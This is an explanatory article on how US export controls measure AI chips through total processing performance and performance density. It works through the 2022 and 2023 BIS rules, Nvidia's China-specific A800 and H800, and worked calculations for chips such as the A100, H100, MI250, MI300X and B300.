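# Total processing performance and performance density: how US export controls measure AI chips

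## Why export controls needed a number for AI chips

The United States relies mainly on two figures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, to decide which artificial-intelligence chips need a government licence before a seller may ship them to China and some other countries. TPP is a chip's peak arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers these export controls, introduced both in October 2023 to replace an October 2022 test that combined computing speed with the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Within weeks of the 2022 test, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, was offering Chinese customers a chip whose links were slow enough to put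 it outside the test.

### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic AI models need in bulk. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which multiplies one grid of numbers by another. The chip does this by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call each of these steps a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first built to draw images but suits AI because it performs very many of these steps at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the "tensor cores" that Nvidia added to its data-centre GPUs in 2017. Each core multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which makes 64 multiply-accumulates.

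Chipmakers quote a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, or TOPS (TFLOPS for floating-point numbers, the computer's form of scientific notation). This is a theoretical peak, and real programs often run slower. It also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while much AI work needs only 16 or fewer. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the same chip might run at 300 TOPS with 16-bit numbers and 600 TOPS with 8-bit ones. A limit on speed alone could cover the chip at one precision but not the other. Multiplying the speed in TOPS by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases.

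The circuits are on a die, a piece of silicon that the factory cuts from a wafer. A manufacturing process, or node, is a generation of factory technique. Newer nodes generally fit more transistors into the same area and make them faster and more efficient. The optical equipment that prints the circuit pattern limits the size of a die, because it can cover only so much of the wafer at a time. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had been close to that limit for some years, and with the Blackwell generation of 2024 the company began joining more than one die in a package. The "chip" a customer buys may therefore hold several dies.

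Large models need many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another over links called the interconnect. Interconnect speed is usually given in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's interconnect is called NVLink. A designer can change a chip's interconnect speed without changing its arithmetic speed, or the reverse.

### Licences, list entries and country groups

An export licence is government permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that may need a licence. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number, and describes its goods by their technical features. The entry for AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for a group that includes equipment and components. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such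 chips.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, explained in a guide to the 2023 rules by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology, respectively, and A:5 and A:6 hold countries friendly with the United States. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so the chip controls leave it out.

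When an export requires a licence, BIS may still grant one. It announces in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of denial, with a presumption of approval, or case by case. The decision can depend heavily on the buyer. In CSET's examples from the 2023 rules, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre GPU of the time, to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. For some goods, a licence exception removes the requirement if the exporter meets set conditions. The controls also apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and, through the foreign direct product rule, to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

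US law also restricts exports of any item based on who will use it or for what purpose. These controls work only as far as the seller can find that out. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which brings civilian industry into military development, had made it much harder for officials and exporters to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes. The bureau therefore chose to control a narrow set of key technologies by their characteristics. This approach requires a description precise enough for an exporter to apply without knowing the customer's plans, and general enough to cover future products as well as current ones.

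### The older measure for whole computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a performance number for computing hardware. Entry 4A003 controls digital computers by their Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The threshold comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree common control lists for arms and for goods with both civil and military uses. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 WT, effective 14 March 2023. Commercial servers with 32 processor sockets had come close to the old limit, and demand for them was growing among banks, hospitals and other users. The member states expected the new threshold to leave room for a few years' growth.

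APP and TPP are easy to confuse because both express peak computing speed, and the overlap troubled some exporters. One told BIS it was unclear which limit governed a sale to China when both seemed to apply. BIS replied that the two measures cover different goods. APP describes the combined performance of many chips in a machine, while 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip. A large computer can exceed both limits, so BIS added paragraph 4A003.z for computers that also meet the specifications of 4A090. An exporter classifying a product therefore cannot use an APP figure, which is in weighted teraflops, in place of a TPP figure.

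### The October 2022 test

The US government first restricted AI chips by notifying the companies privately. At the end of August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that the government had barred it from selling its A100 and forthcoming H100 to Chinese customers without a licence, putting up to $400 million of sales at risk. Fortune (2022) reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had received a similar order for its MI250. According to Converge Digest, the notice to Nvidia also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. The government was therefore using the two-part test, with the A100 as the benchmark, before BIS published it.

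BIS released the public version on 7 October 2022, and the new chip entry took effect two weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave as its purpose to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. Exports of the listed chips to China now needed a licence, and BIS would presume to deny it. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

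- its total transfer rate to and from other chips, counting both directions and leaving out traffic with its working memory, was 600 GB/s or more;
- its bit length multiplied by its speed in TOPS, summed over all its processing units, was 4,800 or more.

BIS gave the example of a chip reaching 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. If a chip supported several precisions, the highest product of speed and bit length counted. The speed was the theoretical maximum with every processing element running at once, which BIS assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The test also covered chips "programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a maker could not avoid the controls by capping the links in software that a customer might later change.

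The interconnect condition targeted chips with very fast links because they are best suited to being networked in the data centres and supercomputers where developers train large models (Fortune, 2023). But the controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a chip that fell short on one was exempt, however far it exceeded the other.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia used that opening at once, confirming to Reuters in early November 2022 that it was offering Chinese customers the A800 as an alternative to the A100. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reports that specifications on a Chinese distributor's website listed the A800's chip-to-chip rate as 400 GB/s, down from the A100's 600 GB/s. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, which addresses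 the rule's wording on programmable chips.

Nvidia modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the H800's NVLink speed as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. Nvidia also reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. Otherwise, Del Sozzo and colleagues write, the silicon in both export models was basically identical to that in the restricted ones. Speed at low precision, the part of the test most relevant to AI, did not change.

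Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight whom Lee interviewed, called the slower links a clear downgrade for a data centre in which thousands of chips work together. A calculation by DeepSeek's engineers also shows that communication speed can limit a whole system. Their DeepSeek-V3 model divides its work among many specialised sub-networks on different chips, so the chips must exchange data at every layer. They calculated that with network links of 50 GB/s, the model could produce at most about 67 tokens (word fragments) per second for a user. In a system whose 72 GPUs exchange data at 900 GB/s, the limit would be around 1,200. The calculation is theoretical and does not compare the H800 with the H100, because the slower links in it are those between servers, not NVLink.

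Software can recover part of the performance lost to reduced interconnect. DeepSeek's system computes on one batch of data while another is in transit, so the processors spend less time waiting. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and reports that the model matched the state of the art. This is good evidence that a capable team could train an advanced model despite the reduced interconnect, but it is weaker evidence of how much the restriction hindered training, because nobody trained the same model on the same number of H100s for comparison.

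### What changed in October 2023

BIS released a revised rule on 17 October 2023, well before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. It explained that it had learned that other chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those already controlled. BIS did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but CSET reads the change as a response to the chips that Nvidia and others had legally designed to fall below the 2022 thresholds.

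The revision dropped the interconnect condition, so a fast chip could no longer avoid the controls by having slower links. It kept the old performance threshold but restated the measure as TPP. It also added performance density, chiefly to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues made a rough estimate of the combined effect by comparing the TPP of Nvidia's B300 of 2025, which they took as the strongest chip available in the United States, with that of the best Nvidia chip that could go to restricted countries. The gap was 3.54-fold under the 2022 test and 23.6-fold under the criteria in force at the start of 2025. These ratios compare peak arithmetic performance, so they leave out any performance lost to slower links under the earlier test.

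The official documents contain two errors. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, the date in the Federal Register, but the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gives 16 November. The revised entry has no transfer-rate parameter, and the press release confirms its removal, but BIS wrote in one reply to public comments that it was retaining the parameter.

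The same rule extended the controls beyond China and Macau, which the 2022 rules had covered. It added 43 countries, by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS was worried about chips reaching China through third countries and about Chinese companies buying them through foreign subsidiaries, so it also required a licence for sales almost anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo.

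Another reason for the rewrite was that exporters had struggled to calculate the old number. The 2022 text never defined "operation", a word that, as one commenter pointed out, the industry doesn't use consistently. Its technical notes counted 2N − 1 operations for each output that some circuits computed from N inputs. Elsewhere they counted "bit-manipulation" as an operation, which led another commenter to ask whether any kind of data processing qualified. BIS conceded that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered issuing a practitioner's guide, then decided to change the text of the entry and worked out the new definition with its technical advisory committee for information systems. CSET considers TPP extremely similar to the 2022 measure and attributes most of the difference to the more detailed instructions for calculating it.

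## Calculating a chip's total processing performance

The technical notes to entry 3A090 contain the method for calculating TPP. In the version in force in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* gives this formula in Technical Note 2 to 3A090.a and 3A090.b:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Doubling MacTOPS therefore usually gives the datasheet's TOPS or TFLOPS figure, which an exporter can multiply by the bit length to get total processing performance.

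Older documents cite the same text under different numbers. In the October 2023 rule it was Technical Notes 1 to 4 to 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) kept that numbering when it reprinted the entry with corrections in April 2024. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the four notes appear as paragraphs 1 to 4 of Technical Note 2, after a new Technical Note 1 on estimating transistor counts. The formula did not change, and neither did an apparent misprint in the instruction that exporters assume the highest speed the manufacturer claims in an "annual or brochure". The 2022 rule had "manual" instead of "annual".

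### The A100 and the H100

Nvidia's A100 has 432 tensor cores. Each can perform 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three figures gives about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so MacTOPS is 156. Doubling that gives the 312 TFLOPS on Nvidia's datasheet, and multiplying 312 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 4,992. This is slightly above 4,800, the level at which a chip falls under 3A090.a on TPP alone.

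The lower precisions give the same result. The A100 runs at 624 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and 1,248 TOPS with 4-bit numbers, and both 624 × 8 and 1,248 × 4 equal 4,992.

The usual speed given for the H100 is about 989 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip's 8-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOPS gives the same TPP apart from rounding. These speeds are for the version that Nvidia mounts on its own server boards. The H100 on a standard plug-in card runs at about 756 TFLOPS at 16 bits and has a TPP of about 12,100, so an exporter needs the datasheet for the exact model.

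BIS uses a chip's theoretical peak performance, as it did under the 2022 rule, and assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims. A poor benchmark result therefore does not lower a chip's TPP. Using the peak lets an exporter classify a chip from public documents and compare it with others on the same basis.

The calculation also depends on the manufacturer's figures. The notes require the theoretical maximum, so an understated datasheet should not help a chip avoid the controls, but somebody has to notice the understatement. An exporter using the notification route must state the chip's TPP and attach a datasheet or similar document. For the more powerful chips that BIS made eligible for case-by-case review in January 2026, an independent laboratory must also check their technical capabilities, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to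 China* (2026).

### Dense and sparse speeds

Many recent chips can save time by skipping zeros. In Nvidia's scheme, a developer prunes a model so that at least two of every four neighbouring weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are zero. The tensor cores then skip the zeros, which doubles their peak speed at most precisions. Chipmakers call this higher peak the sparse speed. BIS counts only the dense speed, which the chip reaches without this pruning.

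Datasheets often give the sparse speed more prominence. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 TFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, with a footnote that both figures assume sparsity. Using either figure gives a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value. The 1,979 figure is especially easy to misuse because it is also the chip's dense speed at 8 bits.

A later rule is consistent with this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) named Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, and cited Technical Note 2 for the definition of TPP. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Its dense TPP of about 15,800 is below that limit, while its sparse TPP would be far above it.

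### Choosing the bit length

The bit length in the formula is that of the larger input to the multiplication, not that of the running total. For example, an A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total in 32 bits, but the operation still counts as 16-bit. Counting it as 32-bit would double the chip's TPP to 9,984.

The same rule covers mixed-precision multiplication. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight directly by a 16-bit input, the bit length is 16. A designer therefore cannot reduce a chip's TPP by shortening only one of the two numbers.

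Some number formats have an ambiguous bit length. Nvidia's TF32 format takes up 32 bits in memory, but the tensor cores use only 19 of them. The A100 reaches 156 TFLOPS in this format, which gives a total processing performance of 4,992 if the bit length is 32 and 2,964 if it is 19. The choice doesn't change the A100's overall figure, because 16-bit arithmetic already gives 4,992.

The bit length to use for Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, is similarly unclear. Each number has four bits, but every group of 16 numbers also shares an 8-bit scale factor, so storage averages 4.5 bits per number. The technical notes do not mention shared scale factors, but four seems the better choice because the numbers being multiplied are four bits long.

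### When the precisions give different answers

BIS kept the rule from the 2022 test that the highest value counts. The rule matters for AMD's MI250, one of the first chips that the US government restricted in 2022, but not for the A100 or H100. The MI250 runs at about 362 trillion operations per second with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which gives values of about 5,800 at 16 bits but only 2,900 at 8 bits. An exporter who looked only at the 8-bit speed would wrongly put the chip's TPP below 4,800.

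By contrast, Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation of 2025, has its highest TPP at 4 bits. Its fastest version, sold in the GB300 rack system, reaches 2,500 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits, 5,000 at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits. The 4-bit speed is six times the 16-bit speed, rather than the four times that doubling at each step would give. The TPP is therefore 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, and the export controls use the higher figure.

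| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 1,248 × 4 = 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 (server-board version) | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 | – | about 15,800 |
| AMD MI250 | 362 × 16 ≈ 5,800 | 362 × 8 ≈ 2,900 | 362 × 4 ≈ 1,450 | about 5,800 |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 version) | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |

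Exporters can often find a chip's dense speed by halving its sparse speed. This works for the B300 at 16 and 8 bits but not at 4 bits, where its sparse speed of 20,000 TFLOPS is only a third above its dense speed. Halving it would give 10,000 TFLOPS and a TPP of 40,000. The error would be hard to spot because the correct calculation also gives 40,000 at 16 and 8 bits.

The choice of precision does not change the B300's tier, since 40,000 is far above the 4,800 cutoff. But a chip one-tenth as fast at each precision would have a TPP of 4,000 at 16 bits, below the cutoff, and 6,000 at 4 bits, above it. The exact figure also matters for any chip when a rule adds up the TPP of a whole shipment, as with the yearly limit per recipient in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*.

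### What multiplying by bit length assumes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still uses a measure that ignores bit length for less powerful chips. Entry 3A991.p, which BIS revised in October 2023, covers chips that reach at least 8 TOPS, calculated as 2 × MacTOPS. On that measure, the A100 could score 312, 624 or 1,248, depending on the precision. The choice of precision hardly matters here, because any modern AI accelerator exceeds 8 TOPS at every precision.

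Multiplying by bit length removes most of the ambiguity because of how designers build these chips. Wiring that carries one 16-bit number can instead carry two 8-bit numbers or four 4-bit numbers. If the chip has enough multipliers to use them all, its speed doubles each time the bit length halves, so speed times bit length stays the same. TPP therefore roughly measures how many bits of input the chip's multipliers can take in per second.

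The area of a multiplier circuit, though, shrinks faster than the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers involves 256 one-bit products, while two 4-bit numbers need only 16. A designer can therefore fit many more than four 4-bit multipliers in the space of one 16-bit multiplier, provided the rest of the chip can supply them with data. Because a chip's total processing performance can differ from one precision to another, BIS needs the rule that the highest value counts.

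The formula also gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. How well this reflects the operation's usefulness depends on the calculation. If a model performs equally well with 4-bit numbers, a 4-bit multiplication is as useful as a 16-bit one, so a user gets four times as much done for the same TPP. A chip's 4-bit speed doesn't help with calculations that need 16 bits.

The B300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of the H100. Its peak speed is about 2.5 times as high on work that needs 16-bit numbers, and about 7.6 times as high on work that can use each chip's shortest format (4 bits for the B300 and 8 bits for the H100). The TPP ratio does not describe either task very well.

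Improvements in training methods can also make a given TPP more useful. DeepSeek, for example, performed most of the multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers. The H800s it used can perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, but their TPP is the same at either precision. A developer who learns to train at a lower precision therefore gains speed without changing how the exporter classifies the chip.

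Until 2006, US export controls measured computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), which took operations on short numbers into account. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) concluded that CTP no longer adequately distinguished ordinary commercial systems from high-end vector computers, which it considered more important to national security. CTP's replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, still applies to whole computers and counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That leaves out nearly all the arithmetic people buy AI chips to do, so BIS needed a different measure for those chips.

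### Errors in counting operations and units

An exporter can also apply the factor of 2 incorrectly. Some manufacturers, especially of small neural processors for phones and cameras, quote speed in multiply-accumulates per second. Multiplying that figure by the bit length without doubling it gives half the true TPP. For the A100, the result would be 156 × 16, or 2,496, which would wrongly put the chip well below 4,800. The reverse mistake is to double a TOPS figure that already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which would give the A100 a TPP of 9,984.

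Another mistake is to leave out a processing unit. Suppose a chip has a graphics processor that reaches 150 dense TOPS at 8 bits and a separate neural accelerator that reaches 60. Their TPPs are 1,200 and 480, for a total of 1,680. Neither tier of 3A090 applies below a TPP of 1,600, so an exporter who counted only the graphics processor might wrongly conclude that the chip was not covered.

BIS does not define "processing unit" in the technical notes, which leaves some doubt about how to calculate TPP even for ordinary GPUs. Besides its tensor cores, the A100 has general-purpose cores that can reach 78 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. Counting them as separate units would add 78 × 16, or 1,248, and raise the chip's TPP to 6,240. The usual figure of 4,992 leaves them out. The strongest reason to do so is the assumption that the relevant speed is the highest one the manufacturer claims for the chip,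 since Nvidia does not add the two figures together. The A100 exceeds 4,800 either way, but the exporter of a chip just below a cutoff would do well to ask BIS for a formal classification.

The notes also don't explicitly cover chips whose units perform best at different precisions, such as a chip with one unit whose TPP is highest at 4 bits and another whose TPP is highest at 16. Since the formula adds up a separate TPP for each unit, the cautious approach is to take each unit's highest value before adding.

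### The dispute over "operations"

One commenter had complained that the 2022 rule left "operations" undefined, and BIS resolved this by specifying the multiply-accumulate. BIS also met another commenter's request for a formula or at least a list of the parameters to include.

The new definition also excludes "bit-manipulation", which had worried one commenter, so moving, sorting or comparing data does not add to a chip's score. The commenter had asked how to classify a component that exceeded the limits but was made for a router or switch, which direct network traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had never meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment or components designed for it. Entry 4A090 would not apply to routers or switches because the Bureau would not classify them as computers.

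Disagreements of this kind long predate AI chips. Lawrence's *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* examined an earlier measure for computers and found that new and varied designs made it hard to interpret consistently. Disputed points included which instructions to count, how many bits an operand had and how to treat non-arithmetic processing. Officials had drafted a handbook to explain the method, whereas the definition of TPP settles all three points in the rule itself. The definition works less well for chips without a fixed set of multipliers.

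### Programmable and in-memory chips

A field-programmable logic device, of which the field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is the best-known type, is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after buying it. One commenter told BIS that such chips have no inherent ability to calculate, and asked for a practical manual or a measure borrowed from other entries on the control list. BIS replied that the rewritten entry dealt with the problem. The entry explicitly covers these devices, but the technical notes give no separate method for calculating their performance.

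An exporter can start with the multipliers built into the chip. In many AMD devices, each of these multiplies a 27-bit number by an 18-bit number, so the bit length is 27. A chip with 10,000 such multipliers running at 800 million clock cycles per second would perform 8 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. The TPP from these multipliers would be 2 × 8 × 27, or 432. If the manufacturer also advertised a faster speed at 8 bits, the exporter would have to calculate the TPP at that speed too and use the higher of the two values.

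The "maximum value theoretically possible" is difficult to determine because a customer could build more multipliers out of the chip's general-purpose logic, and how many would depend on the engineer's skill. Assuming that the maximum equals the manufacturer's highest claim is much more useful here than for a GPU, because it gives the exporter a definite number. However, two similar devices could receive different TPPs if one manufacturer advertised more aggressively than the other.

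In-memory processors, which the entry also names, perform arithmetic inside or beside the memory that holds the data. Some work on one bit at a time and need many steps to multiply two longer numbers. For these, the exporter has to count completed multiply-accumulates at the stated bit length. If a chip performs 4,000 trillion one-bit operations per second and needs 64 of them for one 8-bit operation, its 8-bit speed is 62.5 TOPS and its TPP at that precision is 500. Multiplying the 4,000 by 8 would give 32,000, which is 64 times too high. But if the manufacturer also designed the chip to run models with one-bit numbers, the chip's TPP would be 4,000, the higher of its values at the two precisions.

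Other in-memory designs use analogue circuits. They typically store each weight as an electrical conductance and apply the input as a voltage, so that the currents add up along a wire. This performs a multiply-accumulate, but not digitally. Entry 3A090 applies to chips with at least one digital processing unit, while the TPP formula adds up "all processing units" without specifying "digital". On a literal reading, an analogue array counts towards TPP if the same chip also has a digital processing unit, and a purely analogue chip is outside the entry. BIS's technical notes do not address the point.

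### Several dies in one package

Many of the newest accelerators contain more than one die, so their TPP depends on whether "integrated circuit" means a single die or the whole package. The wording of 3A090 suggests that it means the package. The definition of performance density refers to the "logic dies" of an integrated circuit, and the note on transistor counts refers to the "final packaged IC". The exporter should therefore add up the TPP of all the dies in the package, just as performance density requires adding up their area.

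AMD built the MI250 from two identical processor dies, each providing half of the chip's 362 TFLOPS at 16 bits. One die has a TPP of about 2,900, and the package has about 5,800. If each die counted separately, a manufacturer could stay below the 4,800 threshold by splitting a large chip into smaller dies and joining them in one package.

Performance is added together only within a package, because 4A090 also depends on the performance of a single chip. A circuit board or server may carry several separately packaged chips, and its datasheet may give only their combined speed. For example, Nvidia's published total for a server with eight H100s is about 32,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity. To find the TPP of one chip, the exporter has to divide by eight, halve the result to get the dense speed, and multiply by 8 bits, which again gives about 15,800.

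## Measuring die area and calculating performance density

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its applicable die area in square millimetres. Under paragraph 4 of Technical Note 2 to 3A090, applicable die area covers "all die area of logic dies" made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. Deciding which silicon to count is difficult, and so is finding its area, since datasheets usually give a chip's speed but often omit its die size.

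A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current in a channel on and off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate sits on top. In a FinFET, the channel rises from the surface as a thin fin and the gate covers it on three sides. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, says in *Transistor Structure* that FinFETs can run at a significantly lower voltage than planar transistors. Intel introduced the FinFET in 2011 and has since moved to a gate-all-around design, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely (Intel, 2026). FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors are both non-planar.

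An exporter can't tell from the number in a process's name whether its transistors are planar. Intel adopted FinFETs at 22 nanometres and TSMC at 16, while other companies sell planar processes at 22. BIS's companion rule on chipmaking equipment has a broader test. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the newly listed equipment is for logic chips that either have non-planar transistors or come from a process of 16/14 nanometres or less. The definition of applicable die area has only the transistor criterion, so a planar die from a 14-nanometre process would add nothing to the area.

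### The A100

Nvidia gives the area of the A100's single die as 826 mm². The die comes from TSMC's 7-nanometre FinFET process, so all of it counts:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

This is slightly above 5.92, the upper tier's density threshold for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The A100 would be in that tier anyway, because its TPP exceeds 4,800.

The tensor cores take up only part of the 826 mm². The rest includes general-purpose cores, caches, memory controllers and NVLink circuits. An exporter who counted only the area that performs AI arithmetic would get a much higher density. The exporter would also have to decide which circuits to include, which isn't necessary when counting whole dies.

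### Which silicon counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published most of the official guidance on area in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (December 2023). BIS says exporters should count the whole logic die, including any static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that designers build into a processor as cache.

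High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in most AI accelerators, does not count towards die area. BIS's reason was that HBM is memory and not logic. That distinction was clear in 2023, but the bottom die of each stack, which connects the stack to the processor, is becoming more like a logic chip. For HBM4, the latest generation, Samsung moved this base die to SF4, its 4-nanometre FinFET logic process, according to the semiconductor research newsletter SemiAnalysis. On a literal reading of the technical note, such a base die might count. Eight base dies of about 120 mm² each would add 960 mm², which would cut the density of a chip with 1,600 mm² of other logic by more than a third. BIS's answer excludes "all this area", and it is safer for an exporter to do the same, because a smaller area gives a higher density and therefore the stricter classification.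 For the same reason, it is safer to exclude a separate die that holds only SRAM, which the guidance does not mention.

Many accelerators place their dies on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A passive interposer has no transistors, so it adds nothing to the die area. Some designs use an active interposer, which does have transistors. If these are FinFETs, the interposer is probably a logic die whose area counts.

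BIS told exporters to count the area of each logic chiplet (a small die that designers combine with others in a package) if its transistors are non-planar and to leave out planar ones. An input/output die, which handles traffic between the processor and the outside, is therefore excluded if it is made on a 28-nanometre planar process but counts in full if it is made on a 12- or 14-nanometre FinFET process, even though both processes are old. If a designer stacks logic dies, the area of every level counts, so stacking does not reduce the total.

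BIS wrote that it knew of no single logic die with both planar and non-planar transistors, and offered to respond to concrete examples. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) cautions that these answers are informative but not binding. A company that wants to rely on such an answer can apply for a licence or request an advisory opinion, which is not strictly binding either but gives BIS's official position.

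### Chips with several dies

AMD's MI250 is a simple case because its two processor dies are identical. Each is about 724 mm² by published estimates, and both are made on a FinFET process, so the applicable die area is 1,448 mm². The package has a TPP of about 5,800, which gives a performance density of about 4.0. One die alone would have half the TPP and half the area, so its density would be the same. Splitting a chip into smaller ones therefore does not by itself lower its performance density.

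AMD's later MI300X is more complicated. It has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, stacked on four larger dies of about 370 mm² that hold cache, memory controllers and links. Its peak dense speed is about 1,307 TFLOPS at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 20,900. The calculation is:

- compute dies: 8 × 115 = 920 mm²
- dies underneath: 4 × 370 = 1,480 mm²
- applicable die area: 2,400 mm²
- performance density: 20,900 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 8.7

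The lower dies count toward the applicable die area because they are logic dies made on a 6-nanometre FinFET process. The chip's HBM and passive interposer are excluded. If AMD had used a planar process for the lower dies, the applicable die area would be 920 mm² and the performance density about 22.7, with no change in the chip's peak speed. The process used for dies that perform no AI arithmetic can therefore change the density by a factor of more than two.

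### Why planar silicon is left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the October 2023 rule that it was adding performance density to prevent "technical workarounds". Excluding planar silicon from the die area fits that purpose, because otherwise a designer could lower the density by adding cheap planar silicon.

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 mm² of FinFET logic has a density of 6.67, which puts it in the upper tier. Suppose its designer adds a 400 mm² die made on a 28-nanometre planar process to the package. If all silicon counted, the density would fall to 2,000 ÷ 700, or 2.86, low enough to take the chip out of 3A090 altogether. The chip would be just as fast, and the extra die would be fairly cheap because wafers from a leading process cost several times as much as 28-nanometre ones. Because the rule excludes planar silicon, the density stays at 6.67.

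This makes padding more expensive but does not rule it out. A 400 mm² die from an old 16-nanometre FinFET process would still count in full and give the same 2.86. BIS could object that a die with no useful circuits is not a "logic die", a term the technical notes do not define. That objection would be harder to make if the designer filled the space with cache.

### Chips with only planar transistors

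If every logic die in a chip is planar, the applicable die area is zero and performance density is undefined. BIS told exporters to exclude planar chiplets, but its 2023 guidance does not explain what to do when every die is excluded.

The most sensible reading is that such a chip has no performance density and so can't meet any test that requires one. It would then fall under 3A090 only if its TPP reached 4,800, because that is the only criterion that doesn't involve density. The alternative is to treat the density as infinite, since the ratio grows without limit as the area shrinks. That would put every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more in the upper tier, which would be strange because the oldest technology would be treated most strictly.

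Planar chips can be fast enough for this to matter. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI accelerator from 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre planar process and reached 92 TOPS at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 736. Three such dies in one package would have a TPP of 2,208.

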